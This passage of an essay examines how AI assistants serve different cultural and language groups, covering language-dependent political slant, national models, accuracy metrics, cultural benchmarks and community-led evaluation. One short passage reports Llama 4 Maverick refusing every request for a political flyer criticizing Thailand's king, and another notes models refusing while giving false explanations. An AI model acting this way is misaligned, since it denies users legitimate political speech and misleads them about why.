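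The study then covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. For countries with less press freedom, models tended to give answers more favorable to the government in the national language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it held when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, so it doesn't depend on treating English answers as neutral.

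The models in the published study are old, but Messing, a co-author, has repeated several of the tests with current ones. All the current models were still more favorable about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers was −0.89. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China of nine models in both languages, so asking it in English does not solve the problem.

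ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots this way. It also reports that when ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. OpenAI forbids localization from changing the balance of facts, yet the balance changed with the language even though nobody had ordered a local version.

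### National and regional models as a remedy

Countries that distrust foreign companies can build their own assistants or pay someone to do so. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes several such projects. Votee AI in Hong Kong has a model for Cantonese, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat is building one for Indonesian languages, and the South Korean government is sponsoring a competition for the best homegrown model. European governments want their own models mostly to keep personal data at home, while many in Asia and the Middle East hope to develop an industry. Smaller economies also fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. None of these aims requires a model to represent the population's values.

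Still, such projects can give more people a say. Votee trained its model for about $250,000, which is within reach of a city or a large charity. Cantonese has about 80 million speakers, and people in Hong Kong use it in schools, hospitals and dealings with the police. A company that depends on those speakers has more reason to correct a mistake in Cantonese than a company in California does.

Whoever pays for a model has the most say, however, and governments are the most likely customers. A government that funds one national model has to choose which language and which version of the country's history to treat as standard. A national model might serve speakers of some of Indonesia's hundreds of smaller languages no better than a foreign one does. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic model in September 2026. It could suit Arabic speakers better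 than an American model but still answer questions about religion in ways that alienate Saudi Shia Muslims or Lebanese Christians. These risks are speculative, because there seems to be hardly any research on which minorities lose out under national models.

In their *Nature* study, Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when it produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. Many national models are built for such languages. In a country with a controlled press, a developer who adds as much local text as possible may therefore bring the model closer to the government's views than to the people's.

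A local model can also carry over a foreign model's assumptions. The Chinese company MiniMax developed Humain's Arabic model, and many smaller developers start from free Chinese or American ones. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training text, choice of languages and rules on permitted content. The results for the Indian versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral suggest that local training may not remove these influences.

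How much a local model inherits probably depends on which version the developer starts from. In Bladon and Bent's tests, Qwen 2.5 favored China only after post-training, so starting from the base model might avoid much of that preference. But the base model would still contain whatever it learned from state media in pretraining, and the developer would have to do all the post-training, which is expensive to do well.

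American models can restrict political speech too. In the Oversight Board's test, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing the king of Thailand by name. If a Thai opposition group built its own assistant on that model, the assistant could refuse such requests as well.

Gordon suggests that sovereignty in AI may depend more on choice than on control. For a dissenter or a member of a minority, being able to switch to another model may matter more than having a small say in the national one. Albergotti expects governments to have trouble preventing people from switching, because open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. But people can only switch if they know that another model would answer differently, and they have little reason to suspect this when a model refuses and gives a false explanation.

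## What it would mean to measure inclusiveness

Inclusiveness is how well a system serves and represents all the groups who use it, including minorities and dissenters within each group. This definition has at least five parts, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Published results for each group could help people choose an assistant that serves users like them.

Coverage concerns which of a product's user groups anyone has tested. Equal quality means the assistant helps each group equally well. Faithful treatment of disagreement means the assistant doesn't present the majority's view as everyone's, and helps a dissenter as well as it helps a typical member of the group. Equal effort means no group has to do more explaining and correcting than another to get a good answer. Each group should also have a say in judging the system, because whoever writes a test decides what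 counts as a good answer.

Measures of inclusiveness can easily overlook the effort a user has to make to get a good answer. In several of the earlier experiments, models often gave a local answer only when the prompt named the country. A woman in Ankara may therefore have to type "I live in Turkey" to get advice as good as a woman in Chicago gets without saying where she lives.

### Three scores for the same product

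Suppose a developer measures how often an assistant answers correctly for five groups of users, with these invented results:

| Group | Share of users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 85% |
| D | 7% | 80% |
| E | 3% | 45% |

If *w* is a group's share of users and *a* is its accuracy, the user-weighted score is

$$\sum_i w_i\,a_i = 45 + 27 + 8.5 + 5.6 + 1.35 \approx 87.5$$

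The plain average of the five accuracies is 78, and the lowest is 45.

The user-weighted score is the chance that a randomly chosen user gets a correct answer. It rewards work on the big groups, since one extra point for group A raises it as much as almost 17 extra points for group E. The score would also rise, to 88.8, if group E stopped using the product, so the developer could report progress after driving away the people it serves worst.

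The plain average counts every group equally, which rewards the developer for improving whichever group is easiest to improve. It also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If D and E are merged into a single group called "other", their combined accuracy is 69.5 percent. The plain average then rises to 83.6 percent and the lowest score to 69.5 percent, even though the answers are the same.

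Until group E catches up with D, the lowest score rises only when accuracy for E improves. It doesn't measure accuracy for the other groups, so a system that was right 45 percent of the time for all five groups would score the same. It is also the measure most affected by chance. A random sample of 500 questions would include about 15 from group E, and with so few, E's true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 70 percent. With 100 questions from group E, the range would narrow to about 35 to 55 percent.

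A developer should therefore make small groups a larger share of the test than they are of its users, and publish all five accuracies with the number of questions used to measure each.

### How tests of cultural knowledge are built

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, and for everyday life those answers have to come from people. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) had people from 16 countries and regions write questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed questions that made sense in only one country and turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each place then answered every question, each giving up to three answers.

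In the short-answer version, a model is right if its answer matches any of the answers people gave. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 of the five votes, so the five people disagreed on many of the questions. When the test appeared in 2024, models averaged 79 percent on questions about the United States in English and 12 percent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

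The most recent results come from a competition on an extended version with 33 pairs of languages and places, which Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) describe in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*. These are some of GPT-4.1's scores on the new short-answer questions:

| Place and local language | In the local language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% |
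| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% |

GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent on the new short-answer sets, as did the best competing system, which gave GPT-5.2 passages from a collection of cultural facts. On multiple choice, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 percent and the best team 94.8 percent. For Morocco, GPT-4.1 scored 43 percent on short answers in English and 85 percent on multiple choice. A model may be able to find the Moroccan answer by recognizing that the other three options belong elsewhere. Short answers are closer to ordinary use, because a user who asks an open question doesn't supply options to eliminate.

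Some of the differences between languages come from the scoring. A program checks whether the model's words match people's words, which works badly in languages where a word takes many forms. When people checked one team's Persian answers, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the program did. Some teams also had perfect scores on the older questions about China, which suggests that their models had already seen them.

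Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) object to the templates themselves in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*. Moving a question from one country to another can produce nonsense, such as asking what the Chinese eat for Thanksgiving. Questions about what "people in Spain" do also invite clichés. Real users rarely begin with "in Spain", so a test that always names the country can't show whether an assistant assumes the wrong one by default. It also hides the extra explaining that some users have to do, because the test question already includes that context.

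Researchers wrote their own guidelines for annotators and built a test of one culture. The test distinguished models specialized in that culture from general ones better than earlier tests did. This is a good sign only if the specialized models really are more accurate about that culture, and most of the Indian models discussed earlier were not more accurate about theirs.

Another way to build a test is to translate an existing one. MMLU is a popular set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary math to US law, and developers often use machine translations of it to show that a model works in many languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) used 200 annotators to review 2,850 of the questions, who judged that 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on a culture, 86.5 percent depended on a Western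 one.

Singh and colleagues released a version in 42 languages, with human corrections for many of them and labels for the culturally sensitive questions. The ranking of 14 models changed more on those questions than on the others. Subject matter may partly explain this, because more than half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and almost none from science and math.

Current models have little room left to improve on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the top score on a shorter version, 93.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*. A high score in Yoruba is valuable evidence of equal quality, since it shows that a student in Ibadan can ask about American history in her own language, but it shows very little about whether the model can answer questions about Ibadan.

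*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge etiquette in 75 countries. Its rules come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based partly on interviews with members of each community. GPT-4-turbo turned the rules into 2,633 short stories that don't mention a country. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he likes the food. The model being tested has to decide whether this is acceptable. It is given either the country (Egypt), the country and a general value, or the rule itself, which is to leave a little food to signify abundance.

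Even when given the rule, the best models of 2024 were right less than 82 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for two graduate students. These scores are too old to describe current assistants. The three levels are still useful because a model that fails with the rule has a reasoning problem, while one that fails only without it may lack the knowledge.

The answer key is less convincing. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of the stories against the website. An Egyptian who always clears her plate at a friend's house would get the question wrong, and she had no say in the answer unless the website's makers consulted her.

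### Whom the tests cover

Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, reviewed 105 sets of test data, or benchmarks, for cultural alignment. Of these, 80 define groups by region and 61 by language. Only 13 use gender, 12 social and economic status, nine age, eight religion and seven ethnicity. (The review prints 37.9 percent for region, but that is region's share of all the labels. As a share of the benchmarks, it is 76 percent.)

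The researchers also checked whether each benchmark considers variety within a group. They classified 102 as majority-focused and only three as diversity-aware. The distinction mostly depends on scoring. Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong usually reward the typical view, while those that compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's give some credit for representing minorities. All three diversity-aware benchmarks deal with values and opinions, so none of the 105 measured variety in what people in a group eat or how they celebrate.

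More than three benchmarks probably leave some room for minorities, since BLEnD's short-answer version accepts an answer that only one person in five gave. Some newer tests also look at individuals, such as the health test with simulated users described earlier.

The review gives Singapore as an example of what benchmarks can miss. In another project, 362 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models and recorded 3,222 cases of cultural bias. One model generated the claim that crime was higher in Singapore's Chinatown and Little India because immigrants there didn't mix with other people. Six of the 105 benchmarks covered Singapore, but none examined gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. A developer who ran all six could have reported good coverage of Singapore and still missed this stereotype.

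### Cultural consensus theory

A test of opinions or customs usually has no official answer key. In the 1980s, anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory to infer one from people's answers alone. If people share a body of knowledge, those who know it well should agree with one another more than those who are guessing. Researchers can therefore use the pattern of agreement to estimate both the shared answers and how well each person knows them.

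The calculation starts with the correlation between each pair of people's answers, which gives a table with one row and one column per person. Principal component analysis then finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of the table as possible. The share it accounts for is

$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_N}$$

where each λ measures the strength of one pattern and λ₁ is the strongest. For three people whose answers all correlate at 0.1, VE is 0.4. If they correlate at 0.7, it is 0.8. Each person gets a competence score for how closely they follow the main pattern, and the group's answer key is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence.

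"Competence" is a misleading word when the questions are about opinions, because a woman who knows what her neighbors think of divorce but disagrees with them gets a low score.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to 12 topics from the World Values Survey. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered as people from each country, using six prompts each, which produced 60 sets of answers per country. The researchers worked out one answer key from the people and another from the models, then compared the keys and how strongly the members of each group agreed with one another.

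| Subject | Same answer in both keys (less / more diverse countries) | VE of models minus VE of people (less / more diverse countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% / 100% | +0.18 / +0.17 |
| Corruption | 88% / 80% | +0.12 / +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +0.15 / +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −0.31 / −0.03 |

Across the 12 subjects and both sets of countries, the models agreed with one another more than people did in 18 of 24 comparisons. On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the right answers but agreed too much. On science and technology, they also agreed too much, usually on answers that differed from people's. On happiness in the less diverse countries, they lacked the shared pattern that people had.

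The exaggerated agreement is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers compared ten models with a whole population. If all ten had correctly reported the typical Greek view, they would have agreed perfectly, and the study would have counted this as inflated consensus. The result is a good reason not to substitute a handful of models for a survey, but it doesn't show how an assistant would treat a Greek user who disagrees with most Greeks. That question is closer to the pull toward group averages discussed earlier.

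The formula can also make a divided group look united. Suppose two people answer four questions 1, 5, 1, 5 and two others answer 5, 1, 5, 1. Every pair either agrees perfectly or disagrees perfectly, so a single pattern accounts for everything and VE is 1. The answer key is 3 for every question, which nobody chose. The two camps would have scores with opposite signs, but this study's version of competence drops the signs. Real survey respondents seldom split so neatly, but anyone using the method to look for dissent should keep the signs, because they could show that parents and their grown children follow opposite patterns.

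### The anthropological critique

Cultural consensus theory comes from anthropology, but many anthropologists would reject the idea that a culture has an answer key. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks from this point of view and found that most treat culture as knowledge (facts to recall) or as preference (attitudes to match). Fewer treat it as something people do and negotiate in particular situations. The rest deal with bias, where culture appears only through stereotypes.

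Their criticisms overlap with the missing theory of culture that Zhou and colleagues described, but are more specific about how a test gets made. They list six faults:

1. The material comes from platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male.
2. Countries stand in for cultures.
3. A few annotators stand in for a whole group.
4. Survey scales replace moral reasoning.
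5. A majority vote becomes the correct answer, and disagreement becomes noise.
6. Questions leave out the situation and its history.

The fifth is the most serious for inclusiveness. If four annotators say that guests should accept coffee and one says they needn't, a majority vote records accepting as the rule and drops the disagreement. That disagreement may have been the most useful information the annotators gave, because an assistant with that information can warn a user that hosts differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep such disagreements, with the annotators' reasons, and that social scientists help lead the work from the beginning.

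The critique is stronger as a list of risks than as an assessment of each benchmark. For example, its table doesn't list treating countries as cultures as a flaw in *NormAd*, even though *NormAd* sorts its stories by country.

Some critics also question what tests accept as knowledge. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) rates 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, for features such as dependence on English archives, a single true answer and no place for oral knowledge. About 7 percent score at least 4 out of 7. One question with the maximum score is about when a Pakistani politician became Speaker of the National Assembly. This seems a poor example of unfairness, since the answer doesn't depend on one's culture. The better complaint is about the whole set, because a test made only of such questions leaves out what people know from practice, such as how long to wait before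 visiting a bereaved neighbor.

These benchmarks are also worth keeping for practical reasons. A developer can run one overnight on every new version of a model and see whether its answers about Morocco got worse. A four-hour discussion in Casablanca can't be repeated that often. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that they define "culture" more narrowly than an anthropologist would, and they use national borders so that they can feasibly recruit annotators and cover many places. Without that compromise, there would be no 31 percent figure for Morocco, and a company could more easily claim that its assistant serves Moroccans well.

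The two sides disagree less if benchmarks are used mainly to find failures. A model that can't name a common Moroccan breakfast has a problem under almost any theory of culture. But a model could answer any number of such trivia questions correctly and still give bad advice to a Moroccan whose family eats something else.

### Evaluation led by communities

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) at Google Research tried a different method in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. In their view, most tests check only surface details and miss what those details mean. They take the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that one eyelid closed, while a thick description explains that the man was sharing a joke or making fun of somebody else's wink.

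Researchers worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, using AI-generated images. Images make the method easy to see, but how well it carries over to text is an open question. Participants wrote their own prompts, such as one for an image of a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They first commented on the resulting images individually, then met in groups for about four hours to discuss them and try new prompts. The researchers deliberately didn't define what counts as a good representation.

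People judged the images by five criteria. Some details were incorrect, such as the shape of the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka. Others were missing, such as beaches in pictures of an island. Some images weren't specific enough, such as those showing a sari from the wrong region. Some were incoherent. One participant, for example, had never seen women wear jewelry to the Press Club, where they go to protest. Others had the wrong connotations. Many Pakistani men have beards, but a set of pictures in which every man has one repeats a foreign stereotype.

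An ordinary benchmark can catch only the incorrect details. Each picture of a bearded man could pass a test of accuracy, and the problem would appear only when somebody from Pakistan looked at all of them together. Similarly, an assistant could describe a Tamil wedding without a factual error and still make it sound like a museum exhibit.

The discussions also revealed disagreements that average ratings would have hidden. In Pakistan, one participant wanted images of women to show the traditional clothes most women wear in a bazaar. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture and that one of the four could show a woman from "a modern society". A woman from Kashmir pointed out that adding a woman in a hijab counts as diversity in the West but shows the majority where she lives. She wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

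This kind of evaluation takes a lot of time. The workshops took about 150 hours of participants' time, not counting transcription and analysis. A developer that held one workshop of 12 people in each of 100 countries would need 4,800 hours of participants' time, and might have to repeat the workshops for the next model. Qadri and colleagues accept that the method doesn't scale well. They want it to complement ordinary tests, which they consider adequate for things like landmarks.

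Deciding who speaks for a group is a harder problem. Participants from different parts of Pakistan found that they celebrated Nauroz, the Persian new year, in different ways, and one had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Another remarked that ambassadors would want flattering images, while he and others wanted images with stray cats and electricity poles. The researchers recruited through local partners, who wrote to institutions, earlier participants and their own professional contacts. The partners looked for people from minorities, but someone with no link to a university or a research firm had little chance of hearing about the study. A confident speaker can also sway a group, which is a reason to keep the comments people made individually.

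No method of selection fully solves this. A developer can at least publish how it chose people, record disagreement instead of a single verdict, and invite different people next time. It can also ask participants to judge only what they know. One Pakistani participant said he would be a biased judge of images of Africa. He might be almost as poor a judge of images of a village at the other end of Pakistan.

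### Measures for a hospital's meal planner

These methods are easier to combine for a product with a specific purpose. Suppose a hospital in Singapore wants an assistant that helps patients with diabetes plan their meals in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Meal planning is a good test because dietitians can judge the health advice, while religion, family cooking and taste determine whether patients will eat the meals.

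The BLEnD competition offers a first hint of where to look. On short questions about Singapore, GPT-4.1 scored 85 percent in English, 81 in Mandarin, 77 in Malay and 65 in Tamil. Some of the gap may come from the scoring program or from different people's answers, but it is enough reason to test the Tamil version early. The hospital could then collect the following:

| Part of inclusiveness | Measure | What it misses |
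|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of patient groups, by language, religion, diet and age, with at least 100 test questions | Groups the hospital doesn't record, and people who never come to it |
| Equal quality | Dietitians who know the cuisine rate meal plans for each group, and the hospital publishes every group's result | Whether patients cook and eat the meals |
| Disagreement within a group | Ratings for patients who differ from the usual pattern, such as a Malay vegetarian or a Hindu who eats beef | Differences that nobody thought to include |
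| Equal effort | Messages and corrections before the patient has a plan she can use | Patients who accept a bad plan without complaining |
| Equal effort over time | Share of each group still using the assistant after a month | Why the others stopped |
| A say in the judging | Share of test questions that patients from the group wrote, and objections that changed the test | Whether those patients speak for others |

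The hospital should read some of these measures together. If Tamil speakers make few corrections but many stop using the assistant within a month, they may have given up on it rather than been served well. Likewise, patients may write a fifth of the test questions and still have no influence if dietitians can overrule every objection. A workshop with a dozen patients could help explain such patterns and add test cases the staff had not considered, such as a grandmother who cooks for a family with three different diets.

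The hospital should also decide on a minimum score for each group before it sees the results, and plan what to do if a group falls below it. Withdrawing a poor Tamil version would raise the lowest score in the report, but it would leave some patients with an assistant they can't read. Until the Tamil version improves, the hospital would do better to offer those patients more time with a dietitian who speaks Tamil.
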